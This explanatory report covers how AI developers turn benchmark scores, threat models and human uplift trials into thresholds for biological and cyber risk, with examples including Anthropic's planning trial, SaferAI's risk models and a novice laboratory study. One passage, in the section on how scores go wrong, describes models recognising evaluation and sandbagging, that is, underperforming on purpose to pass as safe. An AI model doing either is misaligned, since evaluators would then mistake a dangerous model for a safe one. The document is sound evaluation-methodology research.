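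The refinery had much better warnings available. According to the official investigation, quoted in ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007), it had seen 23 deaths in the previous 30 years and many releases of hazardous material. These were lagging indicators, but they tracked the right hazard. The Baker panel accordingly recommended that BP develop both leading and lagging indicators specifically for process safety.

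EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports that the federal workplace regulator had also concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by using a general benchmark to decide which models to test more thoroughly. A specialised model with a modest general score might then not get that testing, even if it was unusually good at the step that limits an attacker.

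Even when a test covers the right subject, its average score can hide the results that matter most. If a biology test has 200 questions and only ten concern the step at which most novices fail, a model could improve from 70 to 90 per cent without answering any of those ten correctly. A model that learned to answer all ten and nothing else would gain only five points.

### Why most benchmark scores rise together

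AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed July 2026 data from a public leaderboard and included 96 model versions with scores on all 12 of its chosen benchmarks. The benchmarks covered science, programming, following instructions and professional work, but every pair correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single weighted combination of the 12 scores accounted for 79 per cent of the variation among models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar figure, 75 per cent, using 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the comparable figure in tests of people is typically 40 to 60 per cent.

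This shared factor partly reflects the field's steady improvement. In Zhu's data, a model's release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. For an earlier generation of openly available models, Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor was mostly a proxy for model size. Both size and date are easy to find out without running any test.

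A correlation between a score and danger across past models is weak evidence that the test measures anything dangerous. If models have become more dangerous over the past five years, their danger correlates with almost everything else that has improved, including scores on school mathematics. Comparing models released at about the same time and with similar general ability would give better evidence. If those with higher virology scores gave novices more help in the laboratory, the virology score would help predict danger better than general ability and release date alone.

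Zhu tried to separate general progress from more specific abilities by adjusting every score for release date. The main factor's share of the tests' shared variation fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, although the uncertainty range included no fall. He also used the other tests to predict scores on four tests of professional or agentic work. A simple average of the other tests accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in those scores. A three-factor summary raised this to 81 per cent, but only the linear methods, which fitted best, showed an improvement.

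If dangerous abilities behave like professional ones, a general score will predict most of the differences between models, which supports using correlates. But the score could still fail to predict differences in the ability that a threat model identifies as the bottleneck. These studies show how well tests predict other tests, and none of them measured harm.

The shared factor may also weaken when developers change how they build models. Krakauer found that it explained 92 per cent of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent after the first reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The first figure comes from only eight models and the second from four, and correlations tend to fall anyway when scores bunch near the top of a test. The shared factor seems to have survived the change, since it is still strong in Zhu's much larger sample from 2026.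 Krakauer's result is therefore more useful as an example of how the factor could weaken than as evidence that it has weakened.

Some researchers use the shared factor deliberately. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Anthropic uses a capability index to watch for acceleration in AI progress. A combined scale stays useful longer than any single benchmark and is less sensitive to the faults of one test, but it is a less direct measure of any particular danger.

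### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea because they cannot observe traits such as personality directly, and AI developers have the same problem with "biological weapons capability".

Papers that introduce benchmarks often give little evidence that the scores measure what they are meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 such papers, mostly from 2024 or earlier. Only 53 per cent offered any evidence of this property, called construct validity, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covered papers from academic conferences, so developers' private safety tests may be better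 or worse.

A test can be unrepresentative when its questions are chosen for convenience. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers people can handle by hand. A model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Biology exams are limited in a similar way as tests of laboratory help. Examiners prefer questions with a clear written answer, but a novice with a failed experiment may not know which question to ask. Some newer tests are designed to be closer to the practical problem, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about troubleshooting experiments.

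### What a pass or a fail is worth

The value of a test result depends on how often dangerous and harmless models each pass. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer thinks its new model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that 98 per cent of dangerous models and 60 per cent of harmless ones pass a certain test.

Imagine 1,000 such models, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are harmless. On average, 98 of the dangerous models and 540 of the harmless ones pass, so about 15 per cent of the 638 models that pass are dangerous. The other 2 dangerous models and 360 harmless ones fail, so about 0.6 per cent of the models that fail are dangerous. Because a fail cuts the developer's estimate from 10 per cent to less than a tenth of that, a rule-out test can be useful even though a pass raises the estimate only to about 15 per cent.

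The same calculation can be repeated for other tests, each time starting from a 10 per cent chance of danger. All the numbers are invented.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-out test | 98% | 60% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Saturated test | 98% | 98% | 10% | 10% |
| Rule-out test with weak elicitation | 80% | 60% | 13% | 5% |
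| Very hard test | 60% | 2% | 77% | 4% |

Once harmless models also pass 98 per cent of the time, neither result changes the estimated chance of danger. The developer can still publish the score, but it no longer matters to the decision. In the earlier example, safeguards were worth having if the chance of danger was above 1 per cent, and a long pause if it was above 40 per cent. If a model failed a good rule-out test, the safeguards would be unnecessary. If it passed, the safeguards would be justified but the pause would not. With the saturated test, the developer would adopt the safeguards whatever the result.

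A saturated benchmark may still work for weaker models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, notes that such benchmarks can remain useful as coarse filters even when they can no longer rank the best models reliably. If a small model fails basic virology questions, its developer has good reason not to run an expensive trial.

The starting estimate matters as well. If the chance of danger was already 50 per cent, a model that failed the rule-out test would still have about a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, between eight and nine times as high as in the first example. As models improve, the starting estimate rises, so developers need stronger evidence for the same reassurance, even if the test works as well as before.

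A very hard test, by contrast, is better for confirming danger than for ruling it out. A pass is alarming if almost no harmless model can pass, but a fail is less reassuring because many dangerous models may fail too. A developer that wants to do both will probably need different tests.

### How scores go wrong

In a rule-out test, faults that make a score too low are more worrying than faults that make it too high, because they may lead evaluators to mistake a dangerous model for a safe one. Scores that are too high mostly cause false alarms.

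Contamination, when a model has seen a test's questions or answers in training, makes scores too high. Kearns cites several studies in which seemingly trivial changes, such as rewording a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. Developers can look for test questions in their training data or write new questions, as OpenAI did when it tested Astra on recently disclosed software flaws. Keeping a test private also helps against contamination, but Akhtar and colleagues found no clear evidence that private tests resist saturation better than public ones. Only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, however.

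Even without copying a test's questions, developers may choose data and methods that raise their scores on well-known benchmarks, or report only the results that look good. Krakauer points out that this feedback has no real equivalent in the psychological tests from which researchers borrowed the idea of a general factor.

In safety testing, a developer may prefer a low score. Suppose it removes virology papers from the training data until the model fails a virology test. This may make the model safer, but it also acts directly on the surrogate, as the heart drugs did. The model might still be able to help a novice by finding papers online and working through them. To check, the developer would need a test that lets the model search online.

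A model may score low simply because testers failed to draw out its full ability (weak elicitation). Even a well-prompted model may refuse to answer, which shows little about its ability if an attacker can get around the refusal. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping versions of a model with reduced safety restrictions for testing. It also advises developers to allow for better elicitation techniques that users may discover after release, or to treat a result as valid for only a limited time.

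In the table, weak elicitation lowers the share of dangerous models that pass from 98 to 80 per cent and raises the chance that a model that fails is dangerous from 0.6 to 5 per cent. A test used to rule out danger therefore needs much better elicitation than one used only to rank models, especially if the developer put about the same effort into eliciting each model.

Finally, a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in use. It might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Careful prompting may not fix this, because the model is the source of the error. This behaviour would also be most likely in capable models, the ones it is most important for a rule-out test to catch. The Frontier Model Forum suggests comparing several kinds of test and investigating unexpectedly low scores. These checks could reveal a model that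 does badly on only some tests, but would help less if it underperformed consistently.

### The case for correlates

Despite these problems, benchmarks are useful because developers can run them more quickly and more often than better tests. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers can complete mostly automated assessments within days. Tests of specific bottlenecks can take up to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold, and realistic attack simulations are so expensive that it may make sense to run them only periodically. Developers can run a benchmark on every new version of a model, and even during training, so a sudden jump in scores can lead them to test more closely or improve security before the model is finished.

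Benchmarks are also easier to repeat and compare. An outside organisation can give the same questions to models from several companies and find out whether one company's "safe" model is stronger than another's "dangerous" one. The test conditions have to match, because companies often run and score the same benchmark differently. The leaderboard Zhu used avoids this problem because a single operator tests every model.

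A developer can settle some easy cases by comparing a new model with an older one. If the new model is similar in kind to one that people have used without safeguards and without serious harm, and it scores consistently lower on relevant tests, it is probably safe to release without safeguards too. The developer can make this inference without knowing exactly how scores relate to danger, as long as the relationship is about the same for both models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that inferences from benchmarks become less reliable near a threshold, where a small gain in score may correspond to an important gain in ability.

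A developer can also commit to a benchmark and pass mark before it sees the result, as Magic did, so that an inconvenient score is harder to explain away. But testers often discover flaws in a test only when they run it. A reasonable compromise is to let the developer add evidence after a failed or flawed test, but require it to publish the original result and explain the change.

The shared factor is another reason to keep general benchmarks. Experts may be wrong about which step limits an attacker, or a model may help in a way that nobody considered. For example, the Frontier Model Forum notes that a model might fail a test of whether it can think up new biological threats and still help with other parts of the work. A sharp rise in general ability would at least give the developer a reason to re-examine its threat model.

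## How does a causal model of a threat produce a threshold?

An analyst turns a threat model into a threshold by working out how much help from an AI model would raise the risk above what the developer will accept. Companies have published only parts of such calculations, but a short example with invented numbers and an unnamed attack can show a complete one.

### From an attack to a limit on uplift

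The analyst first chooses the harm and the actor. Suppose the harm is an attack that causes $10 billion of damage, and the actors are small groups with a basic scientific education, some money and a year to work. The choice of actor matters because a model that explains standard methods could be valuable to amateurs but would add little to the chances of a government laboratory that already has experts.

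The analyst then splits the route to the attack into stages that must all succeed and estimates, for each one, how often a group that reaches it would get through without AI.

| Stage | Chance of success without AI | Most that perfect help at this stage could multiply overall success by |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 10 |
| D | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| E | 0.5 | 2 |

Multiplying the five chances gives 0.003, so about 3 attempts in 1,000 would succeed. The expected harm is then

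expected harm per year = *N* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ) × *D*

where *N* is the number of attempts per year, each *p* is the chance of getting through one stage, and *D* is the damage from a successful attack. If ten groups try each year, the expected harm is 10 × 0.003 × $10 billion, or $300 million a year. This is a long-run average. In most years nothing would happen, and about once every 33 years there would be a $10 billion disaster.

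Stage C is the bottleneck. A model that raised the chance of success at stage A from 0.5 to 1.0 would double the overall chance, to 0.006. A model that raised the chance at stage C from 0.1 to 0.5 would increase the overall chance fivefold, to 0.015, even though half the groups would still fail there. A developer that tested only stage A would give the first model the top score and find nothing alarming in the second, which is much more dangerous.

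Checking only the bottleneck can also mislead, because a model may help a little at every stage. If it raised the chance of success at each of the five stages by 38 per cent of its starting value, overall success would again be about five times as likely, since 1.38⁵ is about 5.

To set a threshold, the analyst needs to know how much risk the developer will accept. Suppose it will accept at most another $300 million of expected harm a year, which would double the total. For a model that helps only at stage C, the limit is then a success rate of 0.2 at that stage, and researchers could try to test for that with a safe task of similar difficulty. The limit is lower if the model also leads more people to try. With 15 attempts a year instead of ten, each attempt's overall chance of success can rise by only a third, so the limit at stage C falls to about 0.13.

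### What multiplying the stages takes for granted

Multiplying the chances of success at each stage does not require the stages to be independent, though people often object that it does. Success at one stage can affect success at the next, as long as each chance applies to groups that have already completed the earlier stages. However, experts and tests usually supply an average over all groups.

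Suppose half of all groups are competent and succeed at each of five stages 90 per cent of the time, while the others succeed at each stage 10 per cent of the time. Nearly 30 per cent of all groups would succeed at all five stages, almost all of them competent. Multiplying the average success rate of 50 per cent across the five stages gives only about 3 per cent, which is too low by a factor of more than nine.

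AI could make this error more likely. Because models' abilities tend to rise together, groups with a strong model might do well at every stage. A developer that tested each stage on different volunteers and multiplied the averages could badly underestimate how many groups would complete the whole route.

The formula also treats each stage as a single try. If a group has a 10 per cent chance per try and makes ten independent tries, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 65 per cent. A model could therefore weaken a bottleneck without improving the odds of any one try, by making tries cheaper or helping people notice failures sooner.

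### Anthropic's weapons-planning trial

The clearest published example from biology is in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the testing report Anthropic released with the model in May 2025. The company ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the key steps.

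Anthropic set two cut-offs for uplift, measured as the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. An uplift of at least 5 would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic attributes these figures to a "threat analysis", but the card doesn't give the stage probabilities or risk tolerance behind them.

The control group averaged 25 per cent, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 per cent (an uplift of 1.70), and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent (an uplift of 2.53). Every participant's plan contained critical failures. The uplift for Opus 4 was below the lower cut-off, but Anthropic considered it too close to be reassuring, and the result contributed to the decision to release the model under ASL-3.

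That caution was reasonable, because small changes in the scores can move the ratio a lot. If the control group had averaged 22.5 per cent instead of 25, the uplift for Opus 4 would have reached 2.8, and a difference that small could easily arise by chance between groups of this size. The ratio also depends on the grading. In the card for the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had reported an uplift of about 2.1, but the figure fell to 1.53 when Deloitte later applied an updated grading scheme.

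No model could have reached the upper cut-off of 5 in this trial, because the control group scored 25 per cent and even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4. The card gives an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. This may correspond to the average score of 80 per cent that Anthropic had set in advance as a sign of danger when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A very good model could reach that score.

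The scores also give partial credit, even when a single error would make the attack fail. Someone who gets four of five equally weighted steps right scores 80 per cent, even if the step they got wrong is essential. So an uplift of 2.53 in the score could correspond to almost no change in the chance of success, or to a very large one if the model helped people correct the one error that would have stopped them. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world, and relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates.

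According to the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic originally derived the cut-offs for a "real-world" trial and used similar ones for written plans to be conservative. A written plan leaves out practical skill, access to materials and persistence, so a model may well help more on paper than in practice. But a model could also be most useful for working out why an experiment has gone wrong, which a two-day writing exercise would hardly measure. Finding out which effect is larger requires a laboratory trial.

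Even so, this was more than other developers had done. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared seven AI companies and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

### Which tools should count as the baseline?

Developers disagree about what to compare a model with. OpenAI chose the tools available in 2021. Anthropic chose the online resources available in 2023 and assumed that attackers had funding and up to a year, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025). Amazon and Meta compared their models with other resources available at the time of testing.

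A moving baseline can hide a growing danger. If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 30 per cent compared with the best model already available, no single release looks alarming, but after seven releases the chance is more than six times what it was at the start. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) warns that comparing new models with older AI can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal. Fixing the baseline to a particular year prevents this, which is why the Frontier Model Forum describes it as a protection against "shifting goalposts".

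A fixed year has its own disadvantages. The older the baseline year, the more of the measured uplift comes from help that anyone can now get elsewhere. The year is also hard to recreate in an experiment, because researchers can stop a control group from using chatbots but can't easily give it the search engines and websites of 2021. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a fixed baseline may prove too inflexible, and considers the right choice an open question.

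The better baseline depends on the decision. If a company wants to know how much harm it would prevent by withholding a model, it should compare the model with what attackers could use instead, including rivals' models. If a government wants to know whether to tighten controls on laboratory supplies, it should compare the current risk with the risk before capable AI, whichever company caused the change. If companies use only the first comparison, several can each release a slightly more capable model and justify it by citing the others' models. A company could avoid this by reporting both comparisons.

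### Attack chains in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity analysts have far more data than biosecurity analysts, because people attack computer systems every day and defenders record many of the attacks. Google DeepMind used such records to decide what to test. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) examined more than 12,000 instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, along with reports on past breaches. From these it selected seven representative types of attack, including phishing and attacks that use previously unknown software flaws, and divided each into phases, from gathering information to achieving the attacker's final goal.

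They looked for bottlenecks by estimating how much time, effort and knowledge each phase takes an attacker, using data from past breaches and interviews with experts. They think the main risk from AI is that it could greatly reduce what demanding phases require. This affects the formula in two places, because an attacker who can complete a phase with fewer resources can retry it more often and attack more targets.

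The researchers then chose 50 unpublished hacking challenges that exercised the bottleneck skills. The model they tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved only 11. Current models are much more capable, but the pattern of its results is still instructive. It passed 40 per cent of the tests of operational security, such as avoiding detection, but only about 6 per cent of those that required exploiting a vulnerability. Rodriguez and colleagues note that existing evaluations emphasised exploitation and often overlooked evasion. A developer that did the same would have tested exploitation, one of the model's weakest skills, and missed operational security, its strongest.

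The framework is less convincing at the last step. Rodriguez and colleagues propose to measure how much a model reduces the resources an attacker needs, for example by comparing the time it takes with the time a person takes. But they mostly report the share of challenges solved. Someone still has to judge how much a model that solves 40 per cent of the challenges would reduce those resources.

### Putting benchmark scores into a risk model

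Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in a study led by SaferAI, tried to make that judgement explicit. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents models of nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. To get the chance of success, the model multiplies the chances of completing each stage of the attack, given that the attacker has completed the one before. The stages come from a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics.

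The researchers used hypothetical questions to link benchmark scores to the risk model. They took five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two benchmarks, Cybench (security puzzles from competitions) and BountyBench (real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards). For each part of the model, an expert considered one benchmark and estimated the part's value if attackers had an AI that could solve the easiest task, then the next, and so on. In the model of ransomware attacks on small businesses, which had ten parts, each expert made 50 estimates and gave a lowest and highest plausible value for each.

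A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for every part of the causal model from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a spread of possible damages instead of one figure. A developer can then enter a new AI model's benchmark results and see the change in risk.

Estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI available in October 2025. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to an expectation that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a flaw in how the estimates were produced. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

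A risk model of this kind shares the weaknesses of benchmark correlates because it uses them as inputs. For instance, the researchers had no suitable benchmark for social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving access or information, so they used Cybench or BountyBench for those parts of the model too. This meant inferring how well an AI deceives office workers from how well it solves software problems. The method also treats the hardest task a model can solve as a summary of its ability, although models do not always solve tasks in the expected order. The benchmarks can saturate too.

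### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose setting thresholds with Bayesian networks, a more flexible version of the same idea. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point, or node, stands for something uncertain, such as how convincing a model's phishing messages are. Arrows show which nodes affect which others, and each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes leading into it. SaferAI's risk models are simple Bayesian networks, but a network can also include defences, alternative routes and causes that affect several stages.

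A small network for phishing shows how this works, again with invented numbers. Suppose an expert-quality message has a 50 per cent chance of getting past an email filter and a 40 per cent chance of persuading an employee who receives it, so it succeeds 20 per cent of the time. An ordinary message has chances of 20 and 10 per cent, so it succeeds 2 per cent of the time. If attackers without AI write one expert-quality message in ten, their overall success rate is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2, or 3.8 per cent. If test results suggest that a model would make eight in ten messages expert-quality, the rate rises to 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 2, or 16.4 per cent. The network converts a finding about writing quality into an uplift of about 4.3, which includes the effect of better writing at both stages.

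Networks can also combine expert opinion with data. Jackson and colleagues describe one method that treats an expert's estimate as a set of imaginary observations. If an expert thinks an attack works 10 per cent of the time, the analyst might count this as 2 successes in 20 attempts. If defenders then observe 30 successes in 100 real attempts, the combined estimate is 32 in 120, or about 27 per cent. The expert's estimate has less effect on the result as real observations accumulate.

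The Berkeley proposal sketches a phishing network but gives no finished risk estimate. Jackson and colleagues found that no standard method exists for converting test results into the probabilities used in such a network, so the "eight in ten" in the example would still be somebody's judgement. They also point out that society must decide how much risk is intolerable, even when the risk estimate is precise.

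### Missing routes and uncertain estimates

A risk model covers only the routes to harm that its makers think of. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, concentrates on attackers who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company provisionally excluded attackers who might get a good plan from a short exchange and then carry it out without AI. It considered them less likely, but acknowledged that it could not be confident of this and that its protection against them was weaker.

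Omitting a route is especially problematic when AI creates or transforms it. Suppose the route in the first example has a 0.003 chance of success, and an analyst ignores another because its chance is only 0.001. If an AI model doesn't help with the main route but makes the ignored one 20 times as likely to work, the combined chance rises from about 0.004 to 0.023, while the analyst's causal model shows no change. An entirely new kind of attack is even harder to include. Nobody has attempted it, so its baseline is zero, and multiplying zero by any number can't represent the increase. Murray and colleagues list this problem among the limits of their method.

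Estimates for the known routes often rely on the judgment of a few people. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, but only nine took part, and they assessed only the model of ransomware attacks on small businesses. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task, however difficult. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. On the ransomware scenario, where the two methods could be compared, the increase in total risk estimated by the human experts could be more than ten times as large as that estimated by the simulated experts.

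Biologists also disagree about matters that could change a threshold. The experts Anthropic surveyed generally agreed that tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words, is important for making a weapon, but some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated. A model that gives excellent written advice will add little risk if tacit knowledge is a severe bottleneck that such advice can't ease, but the advice could be the main thing novices lack if most of them can pick up the practical skill.

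Errors compound when an analyst multiplies estimates. If five stage estimates are each typically off by a factor of two, independently and in either direction, their product will typically be off by a factor of nearly five. Uplift is less affected than total risk, because any stage that the AI model leaves unchanged appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. So a threat model is more reliable for showing that one AI model adds more risk than another than for estimating the harm in dollars. But working back from a tolerable level of harm to a threshold requires the dollar estimate.

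Anthropic seems to have faced this difficulty. In the month it published numerical cut-offs for its planning trial, it wrote that the risk could not be "quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". It therefore used a qualitative standard for its safeguards, which was to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. A few months later, *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported that Anthropic's staff debated the size of the risk and even whether anyone could meaningfully estimate it.

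### Secrecy, rare events and the case for explicit assumptions

In biology, outsiders can check only part of the reasoning, because a detailed account of which stages stop attackers, and how a model might help, would be useful to an attacker. Anthropic keeps some of its test thresholds and results private for this reason, although it shares the full assessment with outside testing partners. Anthropic also lacks some of the relevant facts itself. It points out that governments know more about the plans and intentions of potential attackers, and the number of attempts in the formula depends on these. There are good reasons to withhold the details of a stage, but they apply less to the final calculation. A company could publish the uplift it considers unacceptable and the level of harm it assumed without describing how to carry out an attack.

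Experience will not correct a bad estimate quickly. In the first example, ten attempts a year with a 0.003 chance of success produce an average of 0.03 successful attacks a year. If a model makes success five times as likely, the average is 0.15. The chance of three years without a successful attack is about 91 per cent at the lower rate and 64 per cent at the higher one. Three years without a successful attack are therefore only weak evidence that the model is safe, and by then the developer would have released many other models.

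Murray and colleagues accept that their numbers are uncertain and argue that this is a reason to publish them. Two experts who disagree about whether a model gives "significant" help may mean different things by the word. If they fill in the same risk model, they can find the estimate on which they differ. In the comparison of human and simulated experts, estimates of the chance of success at each stage differed by 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70 per cent lower. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how many people would attack and how much harm they would do, so more data on criminals' behaviour would help more than another round of estimates about hacking techniques.

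Explicit assumptions are easier to criticise, but improving them requires better evidence. In cybersecurity, defenders can compare at least some estimates with recorded attacks. In biology, the evidence would have to come mostly from safe trials of single stages. If a trial found that 30 per cent of novices completed a safe equivalent of stage C without AI, the analyst would have good reason to replace the estimate of 0.1 with 0.3. The estimated baseline risk would triple, and the largest factor by which a model could increase the risk at that stage would fall from ten to about 3.3.

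## Do high biology scores mean that novices achieve more in the laboratory?

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, developed it to measure the kind of help a researcher would normally get from an experienced colleague. Each question describes a laboratory situation, usually with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own work, and that other experts reviewed them. SecureBio then dropped any question that a non-expert could answer by searching the web.

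Virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on the test, even though SecureBio gave each of them questions from the areas they considered their strongest. One reason for the low score is the format, which requires picking out every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. Another is that each answer represents the consensus of a few virologists, and individual virologists often miss it. SecureBio thinks models do better because they have absorbed the experience of many specialists from papers, patents and online forums.

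Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had scored 43.8 per cent and outperformed 94 per cent of the virologists on the questions they had answered. A year later, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 per cent, better than every virologist who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54 per cent for OpenAI's next flagship model, released to a limited group in June 2026.

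Most public multiple-choice biology tests had saturated by 2025, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* named the VCT as an exception. A score of 54 per cent still leaves room to rank models, but a developer can no longer use this test to show that its model is less helpful than a virologist. It is also unclear how much higher a perfect model would score, because SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagree with the answer key, and the experts may be wrong about some of them.

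SecureBio says that the VCT does not measure danger as such. The test covers standard methods that researchers use every day for good purposes, and leaves out material that SecureBio judged too hazardous. A more basic objection is that asking such detailed questions already takes a fair amount of virology knowledge. SecureBio partly agrees, but replies that a beginner can use tutorials, manuals and the models themselves to reach the point of getting stuck, where expert advice matters most. Only an experiment with beginners can show whether they can then use the advice.

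### What experts thought a high score would mean

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how various AI abilities would affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk in 2028 at 0.3 per cent. The median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT by early 2026. Twenty-two generalist forecasters with strong records gave similar answers.

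Most participants did not expect AI to match the best team until after 2030. The institute checked this with SecureBio and found that o3 had already matched that team by April 2025.

The fivefold increase in the estimate does not show that the risk rose fivefold. The institute also asked about a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and the median estimate was 1.25 per cent. This scenario is much closer to the danger than a test score is, so it should have raised the estimate much more than the test score did. Experts who thought the VCT result was years away may have treated an early pass as a sign that AI in general was advancing much faster than they had assumed. If so, their 1.5 per cent was mostly a judgement about a world in which AI advances that quickly, and little of it was about what a model with a good virology score would let people do.

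Some later estimates support this reading. Several months after o3 matched the best team, the institute surveyed a different panel of 77 people about a similar outbreak in 2028, and their median estimate was again 0.3 per cent. The panels and questions differed, but the second panel did not treat the test result as a reason to estimate 1.5 per cent.

The experts also thought conditions outside the model mattered a great deal. In the influenza scenario, their median estimate fell from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, and if AI companies kept their models' weights private and guarded against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

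### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI's effects on biology, ran the largest public trial of whether models help novices in a laboratory. It took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the 153 participants as mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

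The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They chose these models partly for their scores on the VCT and similar tests, and had the safety classifiers switched off. Before the random assignment, everyone got four hours of training in using AI models. Participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use. The staff who assessed their results did not know who had used AI.

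The five tasks modelled a virus-production workflow without using a dangerous virus. The core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three.

| Task | Succeeded with internet alone | Succeeded with models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
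| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, five with the internet alone and four with models.

The clearest benefit was in cell culture. If models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual threshold of 5 per cent. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 per cent succeeded with models and 62.5 per cent without, a difference that met the threshold. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. However, the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the extra chances of a false positive, so the result is suggestive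 rather than conclusive.

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. They estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86 per cent. This analysis uses much more of the data than the main outcome does, but it deserves somewhat less trust because the researchers had not planned it in advance.

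They also divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead at every step except the last step of molecular cloning. This tally overstates the evidence, because anyone who gets further through a task is counted at every step along the way. A fairer summary is the researchers' estimate, for each task, of the probability that models helped people get further, which ranged from 81 to 96 per cent.

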